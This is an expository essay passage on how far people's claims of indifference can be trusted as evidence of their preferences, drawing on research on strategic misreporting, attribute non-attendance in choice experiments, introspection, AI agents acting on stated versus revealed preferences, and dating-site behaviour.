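*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein 2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007) gives an example that shows how large the incentive can be. An object is worth 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 to its seller and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 to a buyer, with each value equally likely. The two announce their values and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the price halfway between them. If the seller is honest, a buyer whose true value is 1 always trades when she tells the truth, and gains 0.25 on average. If she claims a value of 0.6 instead, she doesn't trade when the seller's value is 0.7 or 0.9, but she pays less when it is lower, and her average gain rises to 0.33.

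Jackson and Sonnenschein note that no other rule for a single trade would solve the problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published a theorem in 1983 showing that no rule for this bargain can simultaneously give both sides a reason to be honest, produce an efficient outcome and leave neither side worse off for taking part.

If Mara's friend overhears her telling a landlord that noise makes no difference to her, he should largely ignore it. If she cares about many things, including noise, she would say it to keep the rent down, and if she cares about only a few, she would say it because it is true. He should give the same words more weight if she says them to him on the way home.

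### Short lists in matching markets

Many institutions that assign people to jobs or schools using ranked lists use deferred acceptance, a procedure due to David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. In one version, each firm makes an offer to its favourite worker. Each worker holds the best offer so far and rejects the others, and rejected firms make offers to the next worker on their lists. The procedure ends when no rejected firm has anyone left to ask.

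Workers can sometimes do better in this version by leaving acceptable firms off their lists. Suppose Ann prefers firm 1 to firm 2, and Ben prefers firm 2 to firm 1, but firm 1 prefers Ben and firm 2 prefers Ann. If both workers list both firms, each gets an offer only from their second choice and accepts it. If Ann lists only firm 1, she rejects firm 2, which then makes an offer to Ben. Ben accepts and gives up firm 1, which then makes an offer to Ann. Ann gets the job she wanted most by falsely reporting that she would rather have no job than work for firm 2.

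The trick is risky because Ann is left with nothing if firm 1 never makes her an offer. Roth and Rothblum (1999), in *Truncation Strategies in Matching Markets*, found that workers who know little about everyone else's preferences gain nothing by reversing the order of two acceptable firms, but may gain by truncating their list, which means dropping every firm below some point. A later paper with the same title extends the result to other matching rules, including some that American cities use for public schools.

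According to *Optimal truncation in matching markets*, if everyone else in a uniform market is truthful, a participant on the side that receives offers should drop options from the bottom of her list, and the share she should drop approaches 100 percent as the market grows. An observer can therefore trust the order of such a list far more than where it ends.

Applicants also shorten their lists when listing another school would neither help nor hurt them. In *Beyond Truth-Telling* (2019), Fack, Grenet and He describe students who "skip the impossible", leaving out a school they would love to attend because they expect to be rejected.

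Fack and colleagues studied 1,590 students who applied to 11 high schools in the south of Paris for 2013–14. Students could list up to eight schools and listed 6.6 on average. The schools gave priority by grades, with a bonus for students from poor families, and each school's cutoff was the priority of the last student it admitted. One student in five left out the school with the best academic record. At the four most selective schools, almost all students above the cutoff had listed the school, but the share dropped quickly just below it. This drop is hard to explain by weaker students liking these schools less, because it began at the cutoff. Fack and colleagues also found the same pattern after controlling for distance and exam scores.

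Reading such omissions as dislike can produce large errors. In a simulation with 500 students and six schools, where students could list only four, Fack and colleagues set the value of the most popular school at 2.5. A method that treated omitted schools as the least liked estimated that value at 0.23, and it estimated the value of another school at −2.08 when the true value was 1.

Their estimates were much closer, averaging 2.53 and 1.05, when they assumed only that each student ended up at their favourite among the schools that would have admitted them. This approach doesn't use the lists, so its estimates varied more from sample to sample. In the Paris data, statistical tests favoured this assumption over the assumption that the lists were truthful, and it predicted admissions better, though Fack and colleagues caution that the tests depend on their model of what students value.

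Mara may also be leaving out wants she thinks are impossible to satisfy. If every quiet flat she has seen was far beyond her budget, she may have stopped thinking of quiet as something she could ask for. Her friend could ask which flat she would take if they all cost the same. He could also follow Fack and colleagues and look at the flats she turned down, counting only those she could have rented.

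### Rules that reward honest reports

Exaggeration is as much of a problem as understatement. If Mara and her flatmates settle disagreements in favour of whoever cares more, each of them has a reason to say that everything matters a great deal. Limiting strong claims can change that incentive. As an informal version, Kim and colleagues suggest in the interview with Lanzrath and Holz that you let a friend pick this weekend's film on the understanding that you will pick next weekend's.

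Jackson and Sonnenschein developed the general theory. In their voting example, two people face a yes-or-no decision, and each cares about it either weakly (1 unit of utility at stake) or strongly (2 units). Both would claim to care strongly about a single decision. If they face two decisions, the voting rule can require each of them to report a strong preference on exactly one.

Suppose Mara cares strongly about the lease, worth 2 units to her, and weakly about the furniture, worth 1, and her flatmate disagrees with her on both. Each can report a strong preference on only one issue and must report a weak preference on the other. The stronger report wins, and a coin settles ties. If the flatmate is equally likely to report a strong preference on either issue, Mara wins an average of 1.75 units by reporting truthfully, compared with 1.25 by swapping her reports.

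With many decisions, the rule sets a quota for how often each person reports each strength of preference, matching how often one would expect it to occur. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, people do best by being as truthful as the quota allows, and the share of wrong decisions shrinks towards zero. The same idea works for their buyers and sellers, who would have to report each of the five values for a fifth of the objects and so couldn't claim a low value every time. *A note on linked bargaining* improves on the result for this case with a richer rule under which the losses disappear exponentially fast. According to *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025), quotas are also the best rule in the later literature on linking decisions.

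Their theorem assumes that the decisions are independent copies of one problem, that utilities add up across them, and that each person's preferences are independent of the others'. The rule must also aim for an outcome that can't be improved for one person without harming another. Even then, someone whose actual preferences don't match the quota has to misreport a few of them, as Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel explain in a 2022 comment that corrects the paper's definition of approximate truthfulness.

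The main obstacle to testing for narrow preferences is the need to know the expected frequencies. Suppose Mara's friend asks her to call exactly five of twenty attributes important, because that is typical of tenants. If only two matter to her, she has to name three that don't. He could learn from her answers which attributes matter most to her, but not how many matter, because the quota fixes how many she names.

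Letting Mara divide a fixed budget as she likes avoids this. *Linking Decisions and Storable Votes* (Costa, 2010) presents Jackson and Sonnenschein's rule alongside Alessandra Casella's storable votes, which let people save votes from one issue to use on another. Mara's friend could similarly give her 100 points to divide among attributes, then use her allocation to choose which flats to show her. But if every point has the same influence on that choice, she should put all 100 on rent, which matters most to her, and her score of zero for commuting would wrongly suggest indifference.

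In quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue uses n² points, so each further vote uses more points than the last. Suppose rents vary by 500 euros and commutes by 40 minutes. For the broad Mara, rent, commuting and quiet then matter in the proportions 5, 4 and 0.4. If every vote has the same influence, she does best with 100 points by casting eight votes for rent and six for commuting. These use 64 and 36 points, leaving none for quiet, so she looks exactly like a narrow person. With 10,000 points she could cast about 78, 62 and 6 votes, and her small preference for quiet would show.

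Survey evidence also suggests that the size of the budget matters. In two randomised online experiments, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared quadratic voting with ordinary rating scales. Answers under quadratic voting were closer to what participants did when their choices had real consequences, provided they had enough points to spend. But these experiments measured how much people cared about some things relative to others, and a method can do that well without being able to tell a small weight from zero. Most survey results also don't decide anything, so respondents lose nothing by spreading their points carelessly.

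### The value of a report

Whatever Mara's reasons for making the claim, her friend can measure its strength as evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a narrow person would make the claim divided by the probability that a broad person would. Her friend then multiplies the prior odds that Mara is narrow by this ratio to get the odds after hearing the claim.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of tenants are narrow, and that 90 percent of those would say only rent and commuting matter to them. If 30 percent of broad tenants would also say this, the likelihood ratio is 3. Among 100 tenants, 18 narrow and 24 broad ones would say it, so the probability that Mara is narrow rises from 20 to about 43 percent. If 85 percent of broad tenants would say it, the ratio is barely above 1 and the probability rises only to about 21 percent.

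| Share of broad tenants who make the claim | Probability that Mara is narrow, given the claim |
|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 85% | 21% |

The narrow tenants are equally honest in every row. The rows differ only in how often other people say the same thing out of politeness, out of forgetfulness or because they are talking to a landlord. A claim can therefore be true and still be poor evidence, and so can a denial that a developer has trained a language model to give. Researchers can estimate the two percentages for sincere speakers by comparing what people report with what they choose.

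Her friend must not count the claim twice. If he starts from a figure for people who make Mara's claim, such as the 70 in 100 assumed to be broad in the earlier example, that figure already takes the claim into account. He should apply the likelihood ratio only if he starts from a figure for tenants in general.

He can then add evidence from her choices. In the earlier example, where Mara turns down quiet at 20 euros extra and chooses correctly nine times in ten, her choice has a likelihood ratio of 9. That would raise 43 percent to 87 percent, and 21 percent to 70 percent. He can multiply the ratios only if the claim and the choice don't share some other cause. If Mara turned down the quiet flat only to keep her word, the choice adds much less.

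## Experiments comparing what people say they ignore with what they choose

To judge Mara's claim, her friend would like to know how often people who call something irrelevant still choose as if it mattered. Transport and environmental economists have collected evidence on this for about twenty years. They have people make a series of choices, ask them which features they ignored, and compare the answers with the choices.

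### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, each person chooses several times among options that the researcher has described by their attributes. The analyst usually assumes that an option's value is a weighted sum, like the formula for Mara's flats:

value = β₁ × (level of attribute 1) + β₂ × (level of attribute 2) + …

Each β is a weight. In the standard model, the logit, the probability of choosing option i is

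exp(value of i) ÷ (the sum of exp(value) over all the options on offer)

With two options, this is the model of error used earlier for Mara. The analyst finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, then divides an attribute's weight by the weight on cost to get willingness to pay for that attribute. For the broad Mara, willingness to pay for quiet is 0.4 ÷ 0.01, or 40 euros.

The basic model gives everyone the same weights. A mixed logit lets them vary between people, and the analyst estimates their average and spread.

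Attribute non-attendance means ignoring an attribute when choosing, for whatever reason. Someone who doesn't care about noise has no reason to attend to it, but someone who dislikes noise may also ignore it to save effort. Most of these experiments use hypothetical choices, so they compare two kinds of stated preference.

### Three ways to treat "I ignored it"

Suppose 100 tenants take part in such an experiment, and 30 of them say afterwards that they ignored noise. The analyst could believe those 30 and set their weight on quiet to zero, as David Hensher, John Rose and William Greene did with attributes that people said they ignored in an early study in 2005.

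A second approach tests the statement. The analyst estimates one weight on quiet for the 70 who didn't say they ignored noise, and another for the 30 who did:

value = (other terms) + β × quiet, for the 70
value = (other terms) + β′ × quiet, for the 30

If the 30 really ignored noise, β′ should be close to zero.

The third approach doesn't use the statements at all. The analyst assumes that an unknown share q of people have a weight of zero and that everyone else has the weight β. The probability of one person's whole series of choices is then

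q × P(choices if the weight is 0) + (1 − q) × P(choices if the weight is β)

and the analyst estimates q and β together. This is a latent class model, because nobody observes which class a person belongs to. It resembles the earlier calculation with a narrow and a broad Mara, except that the choices now determine how many people are narrow and how much the others care. With K attributes that people may or may not ignore, there are 2 to the power K possible classes. Scarpa, Gilbride and colleagues (2009), in *Modelling attribute non-attendance in choice experiments for rural landscape valuation*, used this method on a survey about landscapes in Ireland.

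### Smaller weights, but rarely zero

Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, tested whether 205 people in Sydney had ignored what they said they ignored. Each person chose 16 times between their current route for a car journey and two hypothetical ones. The routes differed in time in free-flowing traffic, time in slow traffic, variation in journey time, running costs and toll. Afterwards, people said which of these attributes, if any, they had ignored.

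Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, put similar questions to 916 British rail travellers. Each traveller chose eight times among three tickets that differed in fare, journey time, and whether they included a reserved seat, free wifi and the right to rebook. The questions about ignoring attributes covered only the last three, because Hess assumed that fare and time matter to everyone.

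The table gives the weights from the basic logit model. These weights can't be compared between attributes because the units differ, but the values in the last column can.

| Attribute | Weight among people who didn't say they ignored it | Weight among people who said they did | Second weight as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll (Sydney) | −0.473 | −0.184 | 39% |
| Running costs (Sydney) | −0.432 | −0.192 | 44% |
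| Time in slow traffic (Sydney) | −0.100 | −0.058 | 58% |
| Time in free-flowing traffic (Sydney) | −0.081 | −0.093 | 116% |
| Variability of journey time (Sydney) | −0.007 | −0.015 | 209% |
| Right to rebook (rail) | 0.863 | 0.272 | 32% |
| Reserved seat (rail) | 1.135 | 0.221 | 20% |
| Free wifi (rail) | 1.005 | 0.200 | 20% |

All eight weights in the third column are statistically distinguishable from zero. For six attributes, people who said they ignored the attribute gave it less weight than others did. For free-flowing traffic and variability, they gave it more weight, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

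"I ignored it" was usually informative but not literally true. In the rail survey, estimating separate weights for people who said they ignored an attribute made the model fit the choices much better. Setting those weights to zero gave 88 percent of that improvement, so believing these people would serve an analyst better than disregarding what they said.

Group averages can't show who was wrong. The rail travellers who said they had ignored wifi would pay about £1.00 for it on average, compared with £5.02 for the others. That £1.00 average could mean that each of them would pay about a pound. It could also mean that four in five would pay nothing and the fifth would pay about £5, in which case most of the statements would be right. Hess allows for this possibility, and for people who ignored an attribute in some choices but not in others.

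One group of rail travellers made nearly the same claim as Mara. These 145 people said they had ignored all three extras, which left only fare and time. On average, their choices implied that they would pay £1.81 for the right to rebook, £1.07 for wifi and £0.68 for a seat, although the seat figure could be due to chance. The total is £3.56, about a tenth of the average fare of £35. For the 221 people who said they had ignored nothing, the total was £14.38.

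Hess then ran a second round of six choices, leaving out whatever each person claimed to have ignored, to test whether attributes that people call unimportant distort their choices about the others. They seemed to have little effect. The average value of an hour's travel time was £8.70 in the first round and £8.00 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Willingness to pay for wifi fell significantly among people who still saw it, from £5.02 to £3.64, but there was no consistent pattern across groups. This suggests that Mara's friend can keep describing the noise in each flat without distorting what he learns about rent and commuting. However, the simpler round always came second, so habits from the first may have carried over.

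Among the 145 respondents who had ignored all the extras, choices became noticeably more erratic in the second round. Hess suggests that choosing on fare and time alone may have been too simple to hold their attention, or that these people were less attentive in general. A respondent can therefore tick "ignored" out of boredom as well as because their preferences are narrow.

### Reasons for ignoring an attribute

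Asking people why they ignored an attribute helps in inferring their preferences. Alemu and colleagues (2011), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, found three kinds of answer. Some people said the attribute made no difference to them, and their choices supported this. Others were trying to make the choices easier, and they had not ignored the attribute completely. A few were protesting, and their statements conveyed essentially nothing about their preferences.

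Alemu and colleagues conclude that analysts should not treat all three groups the same way. A true zero is a real preference, so an analyst who leaves those people out will overstate how much the population cares. If 30 tenants in 100 would pay nothing for quiet and the other 70 would pay 40 euros, the average is 28 euros, but leaving out the 30 would raise it to 40. The choices of people who were simplifying reveal their preferences less reliably, so Alemu and colleagues keep those choices but give them less weight in the estimates.

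Mara might say that she sleeps through anything, that she had too many flats to compare, or that nobody should have to pay extra for a quiet street. Only the first answer supports her claim. The second suggests that her friend should ask again with fewer flats, and the third reflects her view of landlords more than how much noise bothers her.

### Looking for zeros in the choices

Asking people what they ignored takes one question, but the answers depend on memory and on what people understand by "ignored". Hess and Hensher therefore also tried to work out from the choices alone who had ignored what. They first estimated how weights varied across the Sydney sample, then used Bayes' rule for each person:

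P(weight, given this person's choices) ∝ P(these choices, given the weight) × P(weight in the sample)

This gives a range of plausible weights for each person. They classed a person as having ignored the attribute if the standard deviation of those weights was more than twice their mean, a cutoff they call "rather arbitrary".

The next table converts their percentages into numbers of people. The last column shows how many people would be in both groups if what they said were unrelated to how they were classed.

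| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Classed as ignoring it from choices | In both groups | Expected in both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 26 | 32 | 6 | 4 |
| Time in slow traffic | 32 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Running costs | 59 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Toll | 18 | 4 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| Variability of journey time | 61 | 60 | 19 | 18 |

Asking people whether they ignore variability and inferring it from their choices give almost the same total number who do, but the two methods agree about individuals no more often than chance. People's statements are more informative about running costs. Of the 11 people whose choices suggested that they ignored running costs, 7 (64 percent) had said so, compared with 52 (27 percent) of the other 194. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for running costs, compared with about 1.1 for variability.

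These ratios probably understate how informative the statements are. Sixteen choices leave a lot of doubt about one person's weights, so some of the disagreement must come from errors in the classification. Hess and Hensher regard their method as more accurate, partly because the people it identifies as ignoring an attribute have weights close to zero when the analyst estimates them separately. But the method picks people whose choices show little sign of the attribute, and Hess and Hensher estimated the weights from those same choices. Using a new set of choices would have been a stronger test.

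Latent class models avoid classifying individuals, but they can imply that an implausibly large share of people ignore an attribute. Scarpa and colleagues found that their model fit better when it allowed for non-attendance, and that cost was often among the ignored attributes. According to *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013), the results implied that 90 percent of respondents ignored cost. Taken literally, those people would pay any price for a landscape they liked even slightly better.

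Hess and colleagues think the standard latent class model wrongly treats small weights as zero. For example, tenants might all care about noise, but a third would pay 5 euros for quiet, a third 40 and a third 75. An analyst whose model allows only two values, zero and one other, will get the best fit by putting many of the 5-euro tenants in the zero class. The analyst would then wrongly report that a large share of tenants ignore noise.

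To check this, they re-analysed three surveys: one of 368 British rail and bus commuters, one of 996 British rail commuters, and one by the airline LAN with 915 respondents. They first used the standard model, in which everyone who attends to an attribute gives it the same weight. Then they let the weights vary among those who attend to it.

| Survey and attribute | Inferred share ignoring it, standard model | Inferred share when other people's weights can vary |
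|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus: fare | 44% | 0% |
| Rail and bus: travel time | 53% | 0% |
| Rail and bus: crowding | 79% | 0% |
| Rail and bus: text messages about delays | 76% | 60% |
| Rail: fare | 39% | 16% |
| Rail: free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Rail: right to rebook | 91% | 82% |
| Airline: fare | 25% | 9% |
| Airline: refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

They also kept two classes but estimated both weights from the data. This gave about half of the rail and bus commuters a weight of −11.7 on fare and the rest a weight of −0.85. The second group cared about fare roughly a fourteenth as much as the first, but its weight was still distinguishable from zero. For wifi in the rail survey, though, the smaller weight was about zero, and about 92 percent of people had it.

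It seems plausible that many travellers are indifferent to wifi and hardly any are indifferent to the fare. But the remaining percentages are uncertain because they depend on the distribution of weights the analyst assumes. Hess and colleagues chose one that includes many values close to zero but not zero itself. With only eight or ten choices per person, a weight of zero and a very small weight predict almost the same answers. Hess and colleagues add that a survey may contain too few choices in which a minor attribute could change the decision. Mara's friend had the same problem when every quiet flat cost at least 60 euros extra.

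### How common non-attendance is

*Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) summarises three reviews. The most recent covers 32 articles from 2008 to 2023. On average, 47 percent of respondents attended to every attribute, 42 percent ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30 percent ignored cost. The figures ranged from 6 to 100 percent for full attendance and from 0 to 78 percent for ignoring cost. Another review, of 20 environmental studies, found that between 60 and 90 percent of respondents ignored cost.

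After the re-analysis by Hess and colleagues, it is safer to read these figures as the share of people who gave an attribute little or no weight in a particular survey than as the share who were indifferent to it. An observer who used them as the starting probability that someone like Mara really cares about only a few things would be too ready to believe her.

Hindsley and colleagues are more worried about researchers who don't look for non-attendance at all. In six leading journals of environmental and resource economics, they found 70 articles from 2021 to 2025 with data that would have allowed a check. Of these, 48 didn't mention the issue, 9 only mentioned it, 8 reported some kind of robustness check and 5 included it in the analysis. By their count, only 2 of the 70 dealt with it seriously.

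They also re-analysed two older surveys using a model with two classes of respondents, one that attends to every attribute and one that gives every attribute zero weight. In a survey of 906 people about restoring Sarasota Bay in Florida, about a quarter fell into the second class. Accounting for this class lowered estimates of willingness to pay by 15 to 20 percent. For example, the estimated value of an additional ecological park fell from $124 to $101. Among 485 people choosing charter fishing trips, 45 percent fell into the second class, and most of the estimates for catch limits rose instead.

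A person who puts zero weight on everything chooses at random. They may be totally indifferent, or they may be answering the survey without reading it. Hindsley and colleagues present the model as a first diagnostic step, and it does show how much a group of inattentive respondents can alter the results. But it has no class for people like Mara, who say they care about two things out of many, so it can't show how many people have narrow preferences.

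### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have long disputed whether people can report what influences their choices. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices and mostly infer their explanations afterward. If so, Mara's claim would be an inference about herself, and her friend might be as good as she is at guessing why she chooses as she does.

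Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s compared the weights people said they gave to different attributes with the weights that best fitted their choices, and most found only limited agreement. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, think these studies were unfair to the participants. Most used small groups of students, and the analysts assumed that everyone weighs up all the attributes and adds them together, when many people use shortcuts. If Mara always takes the cheaper flat, an analyst who fits a weight to every attribute may find small weights on the others by chance and conclude that she is wrong to say she considers only price.

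Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In the first two, each participant made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. Each home had nine attributes, including its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. Participants then scored each attribute on a 100-point scale for how much it had mattered in their choices. In another study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they picked.

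The researchers looked for the method that best explained each person's choices. It could be a full weighted sum or some combination of three shortcuts: using a single attribute, giving all the attributes in use the same weight, and noting only which option is better on each attribute. The full weighted sum best explained the choices of only 40 percent of people. The correlation between each person's nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films.

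About half of the people choosing homes seemed to use a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them and the 15 percent of people choosing films who seemed to do the same, the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The averages were about the same when the researchers left out every attribute that a person had rated near zero. The high correlations therefore didn't come only from people who knew what they had ignored.

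To test whether participants knew more about their own weights than an observer could infer, Morris and colleagues showed each of 421 other people all of one participant's choices and paid them to guess that participant's weights. For homes, the observers' guesses had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the fitted weights, compared with 0.80 for the participants themselves. For films, the figures were about 0.32 and 0.57. People seem to know something about their weights that observers can't infer from their choices, although this knowledge may come from remembering past choices rather than from introspection.

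Many specialists would not have expected this result. When the researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80. The experts were right to expect more trouble with the choice method, where only 35 to 47 percent of participants correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

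Accuracy varied widely from person to person, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the variation. People who scored high on questionnaires about self-insight were no more accurate, so a person's claim to know themselves well is little evidence of how accurately they report what they ignore.

The studies also show why narrow choices are weak evidence of narrow preferences. Half of the people choosing homes appeared to decide on one attribute, but it is hard to believe that half of all tenants care about only one thing. They may have looked at one attribute because comparing nine of them 100 times is tedious. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may weigh attributes differently in real life than in such a task. Their participants could accurately report how they chose, but this doesn't show that they knew what they would want from a home they had to live in.

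### Why good reports can still get zero wrong

Morris and colleagues found that people describe their weights well, while in the choice surveys people claim to ignore things that affect their choices. These findings seem to conflict largely because the two kinds of study measure different things.

A correlation measures whether the reported weights rise and fall together with the fitted ones, so rounding all the small weights down to zero barely changes it. For example, a broad Mara might care about nine attributes. Over the range of flats on the market, rent has a weight of 5, commuting 4, and each of the other seven attributes 0.4. If she reports 5, 4 and seven zeros, the correlation between her reported and true weights is 0.9999, even though the seven attributes she left out are worth 40 euros a month each, or 280 euros together.

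Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, with weights scaled from −1 to 1. For homes, the gap was 0.12 to 0.13. If Mara's largest weight is set to 1, her seven false zeros produce an average gap of only 0.06, so she would count as unusually accurate. The study can show that people know roughly what matters most to them, but it would not detect the error that worries Mara's friend.

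The choice surveys test whether a weight is exactly zero, and a large enough sample will reject that even when the weight is small. They also let people answer only by ticking "ignored" or leaving the box empty. For someone who gave wifi a little thought, "ignored" may be the closer answer, whereas on a 100-point scale the same person could have answered 10. Rail travellers who said they ignored an extra gave it between a fifth and a third of the weight that others did, so their answers got the ordering right.

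The number of choices per person also matters. Morris and colleagues used 100 because they found in simulations that they needed about that many to measure one person's weights. Hess and Hensher used 16, so some of the people who seemed to misreport what they ignored may have reported it correctly. Other traces of attention, such as eye movements, can help settle such cases.

Mara's friend can therefore believe her that rent and commuting come first, and take "nothing else" to mean that everything else matters little to her. He would learn more by asking her to rate how much each attribute matters from 0 to 100 than by asking which ones she ignores.

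### Describing preferences or showing examples

If Mara asked an AI agent to find her a flat, she could describe what she wants or show it her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but didn't mention.

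Their experiment used lotteries instead of flights. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while they wrote, and the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's 13 choices, and another received the written instructions. Each then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

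The copy with the choices was right 74 percent of the time, the copy with the instructions 71 percent, and a copy that knew nothing about the person 65 percent. The instructions therefore provided about two-thirds of the improvement that the choices did. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard theory. Two easy choices, which most people make the same way, were not enough.

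Preferences of this kind can be put into words, so that isn't why the instructions fell short. When Ellis and Huang had the model write a description from each person's 13 choices, a copy of the model using that description was right 73 percent of the time, which was not statistically different from a copy given the choices themselves. The model's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. Another model, GPT-5.4, wrote descriptions that did no better than the participants' own.

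Choices gave more accurate predictions for 46 percent of people, instructions did so for 28 percent, and for the rest there was no difference. The advantage of choices was greatest among people who often departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences have more parts to describe. By the same reasoning, if a person's preferences are truly narrow, their instructions should predict almost as accurately as their choices, though an experiment with lotteries can't test that directly.

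Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56 percent chose that agent, which is not reliably better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. Mara may sincerely believe that "only rent and commuting" tells her friend all he needs to know, but he would still benefit from showing her two or three carefully chosen flats.

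## Declared indifference and actual conduct in dating, hiring and voting

Most of the choice surveys used hypothetical choices, so respondents had little to gain or lose. Field researchers have compared what people told a dating site, an interviewer or a pollster with what they actually did, usually for characteristics more sensitive than street noise.

### Clicks and e-mails on dating sites

Anderson, Goel and colleagues (2014), in *Political Ideology and Racial Preferences in Online Dating*, studied 251,701 heterosexual users of an American dating site. Users could call a partner of their own race a "must have" or "nice to have", or say they would accept any race. The researchers looked at which photos each user clicked on to read the full profile. Goel (2014) reports in *Sex, Race, and Politics in Online Dating* that users who claimed no racial preference were two to three times as likely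 to click on a photo if the person was of their own race.

A user who sees mostly white faces will click mostly on white faces, so Anderson and colleagues compared each user's clicks with the people that user might have clicked on. Their broad pool contained everyone of the opposite sex within 25 miles and in the age range the user had asked for. But the site hid members who failed a user's "must have" requirements, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a narrow pool that left those members out.

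The table shows the odds ratios that their coefficients imply for white users with middle-of-the-road politics. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a click were twice as high for a member of the user's own race.

| What the user said about race | Ratio, broad pool | Ratio, narrow pool |
|---|---|---|
| Women: no preference | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Women: own race "nice to have" | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Men: no preference | 2.5 | 2.2 |
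| Men: own race "nice to have" | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The limited pool therefore explains little of the result. The statements were still informative, since in the narrow pool, users who claimed no preference put about 40 percent as much weight on race (the logarithm of the ratio) as those who called their own race "nice to have". The figures for Sydney drivers who said they had ignored tolls or running costs are similar.

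Greenberg (2014), writing about the study for Stanford's business school, reports that some people had expected liberals to understate their interest in race to seem open-minded. Liberals stated and showed same-race preferences less often than conservatives, but among users who had said the same thing about race, the two groups behaved much alike.

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *What Makes You Click?*, followed 3,702 men and 2,783 women who used online dating in Boston and San Diego over three and a half months in 2003. They recorded whether users who opened someone's full profile then sent that person a first e-mail. Eighty percent of the men and 55 percent of the women had said that a partner's ethnic background didn't matter.

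The men's e-mails matched their statements. Men who said ethnicity didn't matter showed no sign of a same-race preference, while those who wanted a partner of their own ethnicity were about 11 percentage points less likely to write to a woman of a different one. The women's statements made no detectable difference. Women who said ethnicity didn't matter and women who wanted a partner of their own ethnicity were both about 8 points less likely to write to a man of a different one. A typical woman had about a 16 percent chance of writing to a typical man of her own ethnicity, so a difference in ethnicity cut that chance roughly in half.

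Among users who stated no preference, the difference between men and women is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

Both studies could also be right about men, because a man clicks to open a woman's profile before he e-mails her. Suppose a man sees photos of 100 women of his own race and 100 of another. He clicks on 40 in the first group and 16 in the second, then e-mails one in eight of those he clicked on in each group, which is five women of his own race and two of the other. Anderson and colleagues would find a preference in his clicks. Hitsch and colleagues would find none, because they only count what he does after opening a profile, and by then he e-mails both groups at the same rate.

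Even if he still preferred his own race after opening a profile, his e-mails might not show it. He may open the profile of a woman of another race only when something else about her strongly appeals to him, which would make him keener than usual to write to her.

The order of the steps doesn't explain why women would differ from men, since both sexes favoured their own race about equally when they clicked. Perhaps men did most of their selecting from the photos and women kept selecting afterwards. But the studies also covered different sites, years and ethnic groups, and neither analysis followed the same users from photo to e-mail.

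### Beliefs that look like preferences

A user may skip a profile because they expect the other person to turn them down. Suppose a date is worth 5 to a woman, a rejection costs her 2, and the chance of acceptance is P. Writing is worthwhile if

5P − 2(1 − P) ≥ 0

which requires P to be at least 29 percent. She will write to a man who would accept 40 percent of the time and skip an equally appealing one who would accept 20 percent of the time. If she thinks that men of another race are less likely to be interested in her, her e-mails will look as if she prefers her own.

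Hitsch and colleagues tested in two ways whether fear of rejection affected whom users wrote to. They first looked at the least attractive fifth of users, who wrote more often to better-looking people, much as other users did, with a few exceptions among men. Fear of rejection should have made them hold back from the best-looking members. The researchers then estimated the chance that each message would get a reply and added it to their model. The estimated burden of writing and being rejected was close to zero, and the other weights hardly changed.

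That seems plausible for e-mail. People can copy and paste a message, and rejection was routine, with 71 percent of men's first messages and 56 percent of women's getting no reply. Fear of rejection might matter more to someone approaching another person face to face.

But the second test assumes that users' expectations match actual reply rates. A woman who wrongly believes that men of other races won't answer would still avoid them, and her belief would show up in the model as a preference. A better test would be to change the belief, for example by telling her that a particular man had already shown interest, and see whether she then wrote to him.

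Race may also predict something else users care about. Goel lists religious beliefs, social expectations, a sense of shared identity and physical features as possible reasons for same-race choices. If a woman wants a partner who shares her religion, race can be null for her and still predict her clicks, just as Mara may take flats near a station only because of her commute. Both studies controlled for religion, education and much else on the form, but Hitsch and colleagues couldn't use the essays users wrote about themselves.

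Habit is harder to rule out. Clicking on a photo takes almost no thought, so a user may keep clicking on the kind of face they are used to, even if they would choose differently after a moment's reflection. Clicking also takes almost no effort, so a very slight inclination can decide which photo they click on.

### Employers and ex-offenders

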